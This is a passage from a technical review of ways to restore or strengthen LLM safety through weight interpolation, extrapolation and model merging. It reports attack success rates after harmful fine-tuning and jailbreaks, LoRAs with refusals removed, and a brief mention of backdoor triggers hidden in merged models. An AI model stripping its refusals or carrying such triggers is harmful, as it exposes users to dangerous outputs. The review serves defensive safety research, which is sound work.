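Their pairs can also be used to test whether one safety vector could work for every task. If safety training always moved the weights in the same direction, the difference between the two LoRAs in a pair would point the same way in medicine as in law. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine similarity between fields was only 0.028. This doesn't refute RESTA, because Arazzi and colleagues started from pre-trained models that had never learned to refuse, whereas RESTA restores safety the model once had. Separate LoRA runs also differ for reasons unrelated to safety, and even the two LoRAs in a pair had a similarity of only 0.21.

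The translation worked less well on 14 LoRAs that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public website, including several whose creators had deliberately removed refusals. Coherent harmful answers fell from 49% to 35%, and results for individual LoRAs ranged from a drop of 47 percentage points to a rise of 6. In their main experiments, LoRAs trained with safety data from the start had an average attack success rate of 2%, compared with 10% for repaired ones.

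## Can alignment be restored or strengthened by moving between a model's own checkpoints?

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the aligned model it came from roughly halved the rate of harmful answers in tests on three small chat models, and usually improved performance on the new task too. Moving an aligned model's weights further in the direction that alignment training moved them can also strengthen alignment, but the model's text gets worse if the step is too large. These methods use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. None of them requires a second model deliberately trained to be harmful, and several require no safety data.

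Two checkpoints θ₁ and θ₂ define a straight line:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ = θ₁ + λ(θ₂ − θ₁)

The second form is ordinary task arithmetic. Its task vector is the difference between the two checkpoints, so setting λ above 1 extrapolates beyond them.

A chat model adapted to a new task typically has four checkpoints: the pre-trained base, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, the model after training on human preferences, and the adapted version. The results of moving along the line through two checkpoints depend heavily on which two are chosen.

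### Averaging the models before and after fine-tuning

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, linearly interpolated between the weights of an aligned model (λ = 0) and its fine-tuned version (λ = 1). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four tasks, three times each. They then tried nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that scored best on held-out task data, without considering safety.

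The table shows the results for Llama-3. The first number in each cell is the task score (accuracy for reasoning and code, similarity to a reference answer for the other two tasks). The second is the attack success rate, in percent, on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3% / 1.2 | 67.8% / 12.4 | 69.2% / 6.4 |
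| Medical answers | 0.524 / 1.2 | 0.571 / 38.9 | 0.574 / 4.1 |
| Writing code | 71.6% / 1.2 | 74.2% / 11.7 | 75.3% / 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 0.898 / 1.2 | 0.899 / 3.5 | 0.927 / 2.4 |

Across the twelve combinations of model and task, averaging lowered the mean attack success rate from 10.1% to 5.2%, compared with 3.4% for the original models. It also raised the task score in nine of the twelve. But much of the safety gain comes from the medical Llama model, and without it the mean falls only from 7.5% to 5.3%. For tool use, averaging made Gemma and Qwen slightly less safe on this test, with Qwen's rate rising from 8.1% to 9.4%.

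Most of the skill is apparently gained early along the line and much of the harm comes late, so the halfway point offers a better trade-off than the half of each that even growth would give. The slight gain in task scores might mean that fine-tuning went too far even for the task it was meant to improve.

The choice of λ matters a good deal. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. On the medical Llama model, the attack success rate was 24.3% with SLERP and 4.1% with the straight line. An arc and a line nearly coincide when two models are this similar, so the gap probably comes from a different choice of λ. SLERP's task score was only 0.005 higher, so a developer who picks λ by task score alone could lose most of the safety gain.

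Averaging also restored much of Llama-3's ability to follow exact instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened. This suggests that averaging recovers whatever fine-tuning disturbed, not only safety. Farn and colleagues tested direct harmful requests but no jailbreaks, and compared averaging only with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting. Comparing averaging with RESTA or SafeMERGE would better show how much safety data adds.

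### Returning only some of the weights

Instead of moving every weight part of the way back, one can move a few weights all the way. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, choose those weights as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 256 harmful prompts. For each model, average the activations at the last token of the prompt, in a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.
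2. Measure the cosine similarity between the two averages, and compute how a small change in each weight of the fine-tuned model would affect it. This gives a gradient g for each weight, with the sign set so that gradient descent increases the similarity.
3. Let w be a weight's original value and w_f its fine-tuned value. Mark the weight if g(w_f − w) > 0, which means that gradient descent would move it towards its original value.
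4. Among the marked weights, reset the 0.2% with the largest gradients to their original values. Repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. If the gradient g is positive, gradient descent would lower the weight, so the method may reset it to 0.50, but if g is negative, the weight stays at 0.53. Twenty rounds of 0.2% can reset at most 4% of the weights. The method requires harmful prompts, but nobody has to write safe answers to them.

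A rollback step protects the new skill. If the task score drops by more than 5% in the first five rounds, the procedure starts again and, after each round, returns 20% of the reset weights to their fine-tuned values. It chooses these weights the same way it chose which ones to reset, but with harmless prompts from the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model's activations as the target. After the first five rounds, the procedure also stops as soon as the drop in task score exceeds 5%. Only 9 of the 125 models tested needed the rollback.

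Those 125 models came from fine-tuning five chat models on five tasks, such as writing database queries and summarising conversations, with between 0 and 1,500 harmful examples mixed into the training data. The repair cut the average rate of harmful answers from 33.3% to 1.7% and lowered task performance by 2.9%. RESTA reached comparable harmful rates but lowered performance much more on three of the tasks. In a harder test, fine-tuning the five chat models on 100 harmful examples alone raised the average harmful rate on HEx-PHI to 69.3%. The repair brought it down to 1.3%, and general abilities stayed almost the same.

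The method suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company holds the original weights and can't fully trust its customers' data. The company may be unable to measure performance on a customer's task, and in that case it can't use the rollback.

Some repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals. In Gemma 2B, the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.81 before fine-tuning and 0.97 after the repair. Yang and colleagues explain that the model now rejects harmful prompts it used to mistake for harmless ones. This is a little worrying, because a model that represents harmful and harmless prompts more alike might also refuse more harmless requests, and tests on database queries wouldn't reveal that.

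### Moving an aligned model back towards its base

Alignment training has costs of its own, and a developer may want to undo part of it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied the loss of calibration. A calibrated model that is 70% confident in its answers is right about 70% of the time. To measure this, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

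ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N answers. A model that is always 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

Official instruction-tuned models come close to that example. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instruction tuning raised the average confidence of Google's Gemma-3 models from about 40% to over 90%, while accuracy hardly changed.

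The table shows scores for Gemma-3-12B from its pre-trained base (λ = 0) to the official instruction-tuned model (λ = 1) and beyond. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and MATH consists of difficult competition problems. A higher ToxiGen score here means a safer model.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
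|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 0.55 | 75.4 | 55.1 | – |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 0.61 | 58.8 | 33.9 | – |
| 2 | 11.6 | 0.67 | 10.4 | 0.6 | – |

The halfway 12B model answered more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either the base or the aligned model, and had half the aligned model's calibration error. The 27B version gained more, scoring 51.9%, compared with 49.4% for its base and 47.8% for its aligned model. Merged models also gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts. But the halfway 12B model lost much of its ability to follow instructions, so its advantage was limited to questions that test knowledge.

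Safety declines sooner. Moving only a tenth of the way back towards the base cut the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1. In the averaging experiments, by contrast, models kept most of their safety at some distance from the aligned checkpoint. Those experiments moved along the path of a short LoRA run, while the path here covers a developer's entire post-training, so a tenth of it is probably a much bigger step. Llama-3.1-8B lost other effects of alignment training just as fast, and its IFEval score fell from 73.0 to 39.2 at λ = 0.9.

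The ToxiGen figures need some caution because Gemma scores exactly 43.2 at the base and at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests it may have given the same answer to every item. The sudden drop at 0.9 may therefore partly reflect how the models handle the test's format. Hu and colleagues also found that hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security changed little along the line.

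They conclude that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but their own figures don't quite support this. Every merged Qwen model scored one to two and a half points below the base on ToxiGen, and several scored up to 1.7 points higher on hazardous knowledge. These gaps are small, but a merged model can exceed both its parents on accuracy, so we can't assume that its safety will fall between theirs.

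### Stepping past the aligned checkpoint

If preference training moved a model in a good direction but stopped early, going further should help. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this with a method called ExPO. Let θ₁ be the SFT model and θ₂ the model after preference training. ExPO computes

θ_new = θ₂ + α(θ₂ − θ₁)

which is the point λ = 1 + α on the line. To see when this should work, let Ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. For a small step,

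Ω(θ_new) ≈ Ω(θ₂) + α∇Ω(θ₂)·(θ₂ − θ₁)

The model improves if the last term is positive, meaning that Ω is still increasing at θ₂ in the direction of training. This is plausible because preference training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The formula is an approximation that is accurate only for short steps.

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve published models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion weights. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose the value whose answers scored best with a separate reward model trained to predict human preferences. All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The average win rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, or by 2.1 after correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers, so about half of the gain may come from longer answers.

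A controlled experiment shows how extrapolation can amplify the wrong thing. The researchers trained the same SFT model on different shares of one preference dataset, in which the preferred answers tended to be longer. These are the length-corrected win rates:

| Share of preference data | Before ExPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
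| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

ExPO produced a better model than full training did when it was applied to a model trained on 20% of the data. It helped much less at 40%, where even a small α made the answers much longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned to associate length with quality. A larger learning rate or more passes through the data also reduced the gains from ExPO. Extrapolation amplifies everything the model learned in training, so a model that looks better before extrapolation can be worse after it.

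Unlike in these results, scores in the Gemma table started to fall as soon as λ passed 1. This may be because the Gemma line starts at the pre-trained base and so includes supervised fine-tuning. Answers also got worse when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a base model through its instruction-tuned version. They reason that imitating example answers doesn't steadily increase Ω the way preference training does. Extrapolating between two separately trained chat models also failed, even when the newer one was better, because neither had started from the other.

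ExPO shows that extrapolation can raise the scores an automatic judge gives a model's answers. But for refusing dangerous requests, the best evidence comes from a method that extends only part of the alignment change.

### Extrapolating to protect against later fine-tuning

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, wanted to strengthen a model before release, so that its refusals would survive whatever its users did next. A repair after fine-tuning is no use against someone who wants the model to be unsafe. Let W_base be a weight matrix before alignment training and ΔW the change that the training made. LoX ("low-rank extrapolation") computes

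W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + αUUᵀΔW

where U contains the k leading output directions from a singular value decomposition of ΔW. To choose k, the researchers added only the leading directions of ΔW to the base model and counted how many they needed to bring its attack success rate within one percentage point of the aligned model's. Six were enough for Llama-2-7B, which they had aligned with 65,600 preference examples. They set α to 1.25, so the change along those six directions became 2.25 times as large as training had made it, while the rest of ΔW stayed the same.

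They then fine-tuned the model on five datasets and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning. The last column shows a model without LoX whose fine-tuning data included some safety examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
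| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX protected against harmful data far better than mixing in safety examples, which a malicious user would not do anyway. The models still learned nearly as well, with GSM8K accuracy of 36.5% instead of 37.1%. The result for the obedience examples averages three very different runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%.

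LoX's protection depends on how well the original alignment training worked. On a Llama-2 model aligned with only 22,500 examples, the attack success rate after obedience training was 81% with LoX and 69% without it. On Mistral-7B, LoX protected well against the obedience examples but lowered the attack success rate after Alpaca training by only three points. More aggressive fine-tuning also weakened the protection. When the experimenters trained the main Llama-2 model on GSM8K with a higher learning rate, LoX made no difference after one or six passes through the data and made safety worse after two.

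Perin and colleagues explain the method by arguing that fine-tuning erodes the directions that hold safety. As evidence, they measure the share of the total weight change since the base model that lies along the leading directions of ΔW. For ten directions, this share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 after training on GSM8K. But it would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety change intact. Suppose alignment moved the weights by 3 along the safety directions and by 4 at right angles to them, for a total of 5 and a share of 0.6. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by 5 at right angles to both, the total rises to about 7.1 and the share drops to 0.42, although the change along the safety directions is still 3.

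The LoX paper also mapped the attack success rate for weights around the aligned model and found that the model was in a narrow safe region close to an unsafe one. LoX moved the model into a wider safe region, so the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. This explanation fits the results without assuming that fine-tuning acts on safety specifically.

The larger step reduces quality somewhat, even before any further fine-tuning. LoX lowered the model's helpfulness rating from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5 and shortened its refusals to replies such as "No" or "None". At α = 1.5, the model produced broken sentences. Extending the whole of ΔW, as ExPO does, broke the model at 1.25. The Mistral model aligned with 65,600 examples also produced nonsense at 1.25, so the researchers used 0.5 for it. The safe value of α evidently varies between models.

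A smaller step isn't always safer. Against the obedience examples, LoX with six directions and α = 0.5 had an attack success rate of 98%, which was worse than no extrapolation. With 100 directions and α = 1, the rate was 7%. Perin and colleagues found no setting that was best against every dataset.

### Alignment vectors as a dial

A developer can also save the vector from an unaligned checkpoint to an aligned one and choose λ when using the model. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues call this an alignment vector in *MEAV*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, subtracted the original weights from the trained ones, and added the difference back to the original model at different strengths. Making the vector takes preference data and one training run, after which developers can change λ without more data or training.

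They measured safety by checking which of two written answers the model assigned a higher probability, averaged over the tokens. The safe answer scored higher for 53% of the examples at λ = 0 and 93% at λ = 1. Below zero, the results became erratic, and the unsafe answers never consistently scored higher. The test does not show whether the model would refuse a harmful request, since ranking two given answers is easier than writing a safe one.

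The same researchers built vectors for how expert a model's answers should be in medicine, law and finance. They trained each vector to prefer expert answers over general ones, and general answers over a refusal to discuss the subject. GPT-4 then classified a sample of the edited model's answers to medical questions:

| Medical vector | Expert | General | Avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
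| λ = 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| λ = −0.7 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| λ = −1.2 | 5% | 20% | 75% |

For comparison, the unedited model avoided medical questions 30% of the time when told to do so. Adjusting the edit can therefore change the model's behavior over a wide range, at least by this measure, which sorts answers by type and would not detect a loss of fluency.

Its main weakness is that a vector for one subject also changes behaviour in the others. At λ = −1.2, the medical vector also made avoidance the model's preferred response to 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones. The vector seems to control a general readiness to answer more than anything specific to medicine. Shahriar and colleagues could partly separate the subjects by adding all three vectors with different coefficients. They tried 9,261 combinations and found settings for 22 of the 27 possible patterns of expert, general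 and avoidant behaviour. But a behaviour only had to be the most common of the three to count as achieved. In one setting meant to avoid medicine and finance while giving expert legal answers, avoidance was the preferred response to only 46% of medical questions and 42% of financial ones. Training a model directly for that pattern produced the intended preference on at least 98% of questions in each subject.

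The vectors interfered less with safety. When Shahriar and colleagues added the medical vector to a safety-trained version of the model, varying λ from −1 to 1 changed the preference for expert medical answers by 81 percentage points and the preference for safe answers by only 11.

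## Does merging a safe model with a capable one keep both qualities?

A merged model can keep both qualities. The clearest successes are in medicine and finance, where the expert model's advantage is mostly knowledge. Merges with maths models have usually lost much of their maths ability, and results for coding models vary. Whether the merged model stays safe depends a lot on the scaling coefficients, and an easy test may not detect a loss of safety.

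The usual setup starts from one pre-trained model θ. One developer trains it on a specialist field to produce a domain expert θ_d, and another puts it through general alignment training to produce a chat model θ_a. With τ_d = θ_d − θ and τ_a = θ_a − θ, the merged model is

θ_new = θ + λ_dτ_d + λ_aτ_a

As with Safe LoRA, published models are enough, so nobody has to make a harmful twin or collect safety data.

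### Adding an alignment vector to a domain expert

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, set both coefficients to 1 and called the method MergeAlign. The formula can be rearranged as

θ + τ_d + τ_a = θ_d + (θ_a − θ)

so MergeAlign adds the whole difference between the chat model and its base to the expert. The inventors of RESTA avoided this vector because it contains helpfulness as well as safety. Here that is no drawback, since the experts had not been through general alignment training.

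The experts were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained on medicine and finance, and the aligned model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows average scores on five tests in each expert's field, then the percentages of safe answers to 659 red-team prompts, written to provoke harmful replies, and to 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. Automatic classifiers judged the answers.

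| | Medicine: field / red-team / BeaverTails | Finance: field / red-team / BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained base | 51.6 / 22.6 / 70.9 | 68.9 / 22.6 / 70.9 |
| Aligned model | 58.1 / 98.8 / 99.3 | 70.8 / 98.8 / 99.3 |
| Domain expert | 61.4 / 29.7 / 67.8 | 74.5 / 53.0 / 79.7 |
| Expert after DPO | 59.5 / 39.6 / 68.5 | 70.4 / 35.1 / 68.5 |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8 / 45.8 / 81.5 | 74.1 / 49.6 / 83.7 |
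| SLERP merge | 62.2 / 92.3 / 95.5 | 73.2 / 92.4 / 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 / 98.3 / 99.7 | 74.1 / 97.9 / 99.7 |

MergeAlign's merged model scored within a point of the aligned model on safety and lost less than half a point of the expert's average score, but some individual scores changed more. On ConvFinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, the expert scored 74.4%, the aligned model 61.9% and the merged model 67.6%, so the merge lost more than half of the expert's advantage. The finance average stayed close to the expert's partly because the merged model scored nearly nine points higher than the expert at judging the sentiment of financial news.

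The SLERP merge was less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that it causes more interference because it blends all the weights rather than just the task vectors. That can't be the reason, at least for a straight-line blend, because

(1 − t)θ_d + tθ_a = θ + (1 − t)τ_d + tτ_a

Blending whole models is the same as adding task vectors with coefficients that sum to 1, and SLERP's arc stays close to the straight line between the models when they are similar. The important difference is probably that MergeAlign applies both vectors at full strength. With SLERP, the medical model gave safe answers 88.5% of the time when the aligned model had a weight of 0.7, and 79.4% of the time when that weight was 0.3. Thakkar and colleagues also found that reducing MergeAlign's coefficients below 1 made the results worse.

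The comparison with preference training is uneven because MergeAlign reuses the results of Meta's entire post-training, while Thakkar and colleagues trained the experts on 7,000 examples with LoRA. They used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines this with ordinary fine-tuning on the better answer. When they replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning, ORPO raised the medical expert's BeaverTails score to 89.6% but lowered its medical average to 58.6%. A different preference dataset, again with LoRA, gave 86.1% and 60.3%. The comparison supports reusing a strong aligned model when one exists, but it doesn't show that merging beats preference training of similar quality.

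The safety tests also have gaps. The pre-trained base, which never learned to refuse, already gave safe answers to 71% of the BeaverTails prompts. Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and one of their own examples of an improvement is a little worrying because the merged model, when asked how to make a walkway slippery, replied that this is generally not recommended. They didn't test calibration either. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Gemma models badly overconfident, and adding a whole alignment vector could also transfer that overconfidence. For medical models, Song and Zheng list preserving factual accuracy and appropriate uncertainty during merging as an open problem.

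MergeAlign worked less consistently outside medicine and finance. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a 7-billion-weight coding expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a maths expert worse at maths and less safe. Applying DARE with a drop rate of 50% helped but didn't solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Since both qualities declined, the combined edit may have damaged the model generally rather than replaced one skill with the other.

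### Passing on misalignment

Hammoud and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods pass on a model's misalignment along with its expertise, so a single unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe even when the others are safe.

Their remedy is to treat alignment as one more skill for the merge to preserve. They generated synthetic examples for safety and for the expert's field, then gave both to merging methods that use data to choose their coefficients. In outline, such a method looks for the coefficients that minimise

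L_domain(θ_new) + L_safety(θ_new)

where each L is the merged model's loss on one set of examples. Without the second term, the search can reduce the aligned model's share whenever that helps with the expert's field. With it, a loss of refusals counts against the merge. The search can still only choose among mixtures of the available models, so at least one of them must already refuse well. A contributed model may also bring hidden flaws into a merge, such as a deliberately planted trigger for bad behaviour, that the examples don't reveal.

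Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *LED-Merging* when they merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the aligned model that MergeAlign used, with a maths expert and a coding expert built on the same base. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. LED-Merging is their own method.

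| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 21.5 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths expert | 42.0 | 79.0 | – |
| Coding expert | 61.3 | – | 33.6 |
| Aligned + maths, task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | – |
| Aligned + maths, TIES | 35.8 | 55.4 | – |
| Aligned + maths, LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | – |
| Aligned + coding, task arithmetic | 38.0 | – | 37.8 |
| Aligned + coding, TIES | 45.0 | – | 41.6 |
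| Aligned + coding, LED-Merging | 14.8 | – | 47.2 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 32.0 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| All three, TIES | 41.3 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| All three, LED-Merging | 20.8 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

Merging with task arithmetic or TIES produced models less safe than the aligned one in every combination. MergeAlign used the same aligned model, so something else must explain its different results.

One likely cause is that the medical and finance experts' task vectors contained little misalignment to begin with. These experts gave more safe answers to the red-team prompts than their pre-trained base did, so they were unsafe mainly because nobody had trained them to refuse. Ma's coding expert complied with 90% of the harmful requests on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, so its task vector probably includes a strong tendency to do whatever the user asks.

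The coefficients may matter just as much. MergeAlign adds the alignment vector at full strength, whereas an equal average of three models adds each vector at one-third strength. Hu and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that even slightly reducing the share of alignment training can cut safety sharply. Hammoud's remedy uses safety data to help choose the coefficients.

The difficulty of the tests also affects the comparison. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 99.3% of the BeaverTails prompts, but 21.5% of HarmBench attacks on it succeeded. A merge could therefore weaken the model's refusals without much change in its score on BeaverTails, the easier test.

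Every merge in the table also scored far below the aligned model on GSM8K, so a developer who cared about school maths would have done better not to merge. The MBPP scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score of 1% is implausible, because it scored 59% on a stricter version of the same test in the comparison of merging and data mixing described below. The 1% probably reflects the format of its answers, and some of the apparent gain in coding may come from correcting that format.

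### Separating the weights for safety from the weights for skill

Ma and colleagues blame two faults in ordinary merging. Methods such as TIES select weights by the size of their change, which may miss weights that matter for safety. And when safety and a skill depend on the same weights, their updates collide. LED-Merging ("location, election, disjoint") tries to fix both:

1. Location: for each task, take example questions with answers and score every weight w by the average of |w · ∂L/∂w|, where L is the negative log-probability of the answer. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Do it for the base model and for the fine-tuned model.
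2. Election: keep only the weights that rank in the top fraction r in both models.
3. Disjoint merging: if several tasks elect the same weight, remove it from all their lists. Then add each task vector at the weights that remain on its list, multiplied by its coefficient.

Suppose weights 1, 2 and 4 are elected as important for safety, and weights 2, 3 and 4 for maths. The merged model takes the chat model's change at weight 1 and the maths model's change at weight 3. Disjoint merging resets weights 2 and 4 to their pre-trained values, which avoids a conflict between the two updates but discards both, even though these weights were elected for both tasks.

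To check how common such collisions might be, Ma and colleagues compared the 20% of weights (which they call "neurons") most important for safety with the 20% most important for maths or coding. The two sets overlapped considerably in most layers, especially the attention layers, which move information between words. Some overlap is expected, because certain weights matter for producing any text.

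Their experiment on Mistral-7B shows the cost of the third step:

| Mistral-7B | HarmBench attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Maths expert | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |

Without the disjoint step, the merged model kept nearly all of the expert's maths ability but was less safe than either parent. Adding the step made it much safer, but no better at GSM8K than the original chat model. On harder competition problems it still scored somewhat higher than the chat model, 14.2% against 9.7%, while the expert scored 27.3%. These results look more like exchanging maths ability for safety than preserving 95% of performance, which is what the paper says LED-Merging does.

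It is also unclear why the merged model was so much safer than both parents. When Ma and colleagues kept only the top 10% of weights for the chat model, attack success fell further, to 7.75%, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.4%. If the chat model's changes were the source of safety, keeping fewer of them should not have helped. Perhaps merging moves the model back towards its pre-trained base, and it could then give fewer harmful answers because it is worse at answering requests. Ma and colleagues excluded models that had plainly lost the ability to follow instructions, but a model that had partly lost it might still be scored as safer.

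### When one vector is much larger than the other

A merge can lose a skill for reasons other than a collision between weights. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes an equal-weight merge of two fine-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT. One was trained to grade medical prompts on a four-point scale of harmfulness, and the other to refuse jailbreaks.

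| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged model kept its refusals but lost its grading ability, even though the two task vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011). The refusal vector was four to five times larger in every layer, which is unsurprising given that it came from 262,000 examples and the grading vector from 9,000. It therefore had more influence on the merged model even when both vectors had the same coefficient. TIES makes the imbalance worse because both its trimming and its choice of sign favour larger changes. Where the two vectors had conflicting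 signs, TIES chose the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples to see whether a smaller vector would let the grading ability survive. It survived only in the merge that combined DARE and TIES, where grading accuracy rose to 20.0% but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. They regard this as causal evidence that vector size matters, but the evidence is rather weak because most of the merges failed as badly as before.

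The two models also learned conflicting replies to the same sort of prompt. One answers a dangerous request with a grade and the other with a refusal, so a merged model can do both only if the prompt makes clear which is wanted. A medical model and a chat model conflict less, because most medical questions don't call for a refusal.

### Merging models or mixing their training data

A developer who has all the training data can avoid merging by training a single model on the mixture. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty (here, not making things up) and harmlessness. They started from two already aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the qualities they are used to train. For merging, they trained one model per group with DPO and combined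 the five. For mixing, they trained one model on data from all the groups and tried three ways of choosing the mixture.

The table shows some of the results for Llama-3, and higher scores are always better. SALAD-Bench measures safety. OR-Bench measures over-refusal using harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model scores higher by refusing fewer of them. TSVM and RESM are merging methods that work on directions in the task vectors.

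| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average of the models | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach. On their overall measure, which averages the relative gains in the three qualities, their own method, RESM, improved on the original by 15.0% and the best mixture by 10.2%. But nearly all of RESM's lead comes from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests and counts for half of their harmlessness score. RESM's model answered many more of these requests, which is useful, though its safety score was slightly lower than the original's and the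 data mixture's. The mixture was also slightly more helpful.

Of the 13 merging methods tested, four beat the best mixture on Llama-3 and four on Mistral, but only TSVM and RESM beat it on both. Plain task arithmetic improved the overall measure by 2.8% on Llama-3 and 0.6% on Mistral. On Mistral, every merged model was also less honest than the original. The training may be responsible, because harmlessness data alone had lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, and honesty data alone had lowered the harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4. Training the models separately delays this conflict until they are merged.

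TSVM breaks each layer of each task vector into its singular directions and keeps the leading ones. It then adjusts the directions from different models to be at right angles to one another before adding them. RESM also gives more weight to models with more unusually large changes, and varies the number of directions k that it keeps in each layer:

k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω)

where d is the number of directions available and Ω is the share of entries smaller than 0.1. Taken literally, this rule would hardly vary at all. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by anywhere near 0.1, so Ω would be close to 1 in every layer and RESM would keep about 80% of the directions everywhere. Removing the rule did lower the overall gain from 15.0% to 13.7%, but the benefit may come from keeping more directions rather than from adapting the number to each layer.

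Unlike mixing, merging lets a developer change the balance later without retraining. Song and Zheng describe Personalized Soups, a method that uses this to let each user combine models trained on different preferences according to their own values.

### Merging in a released model

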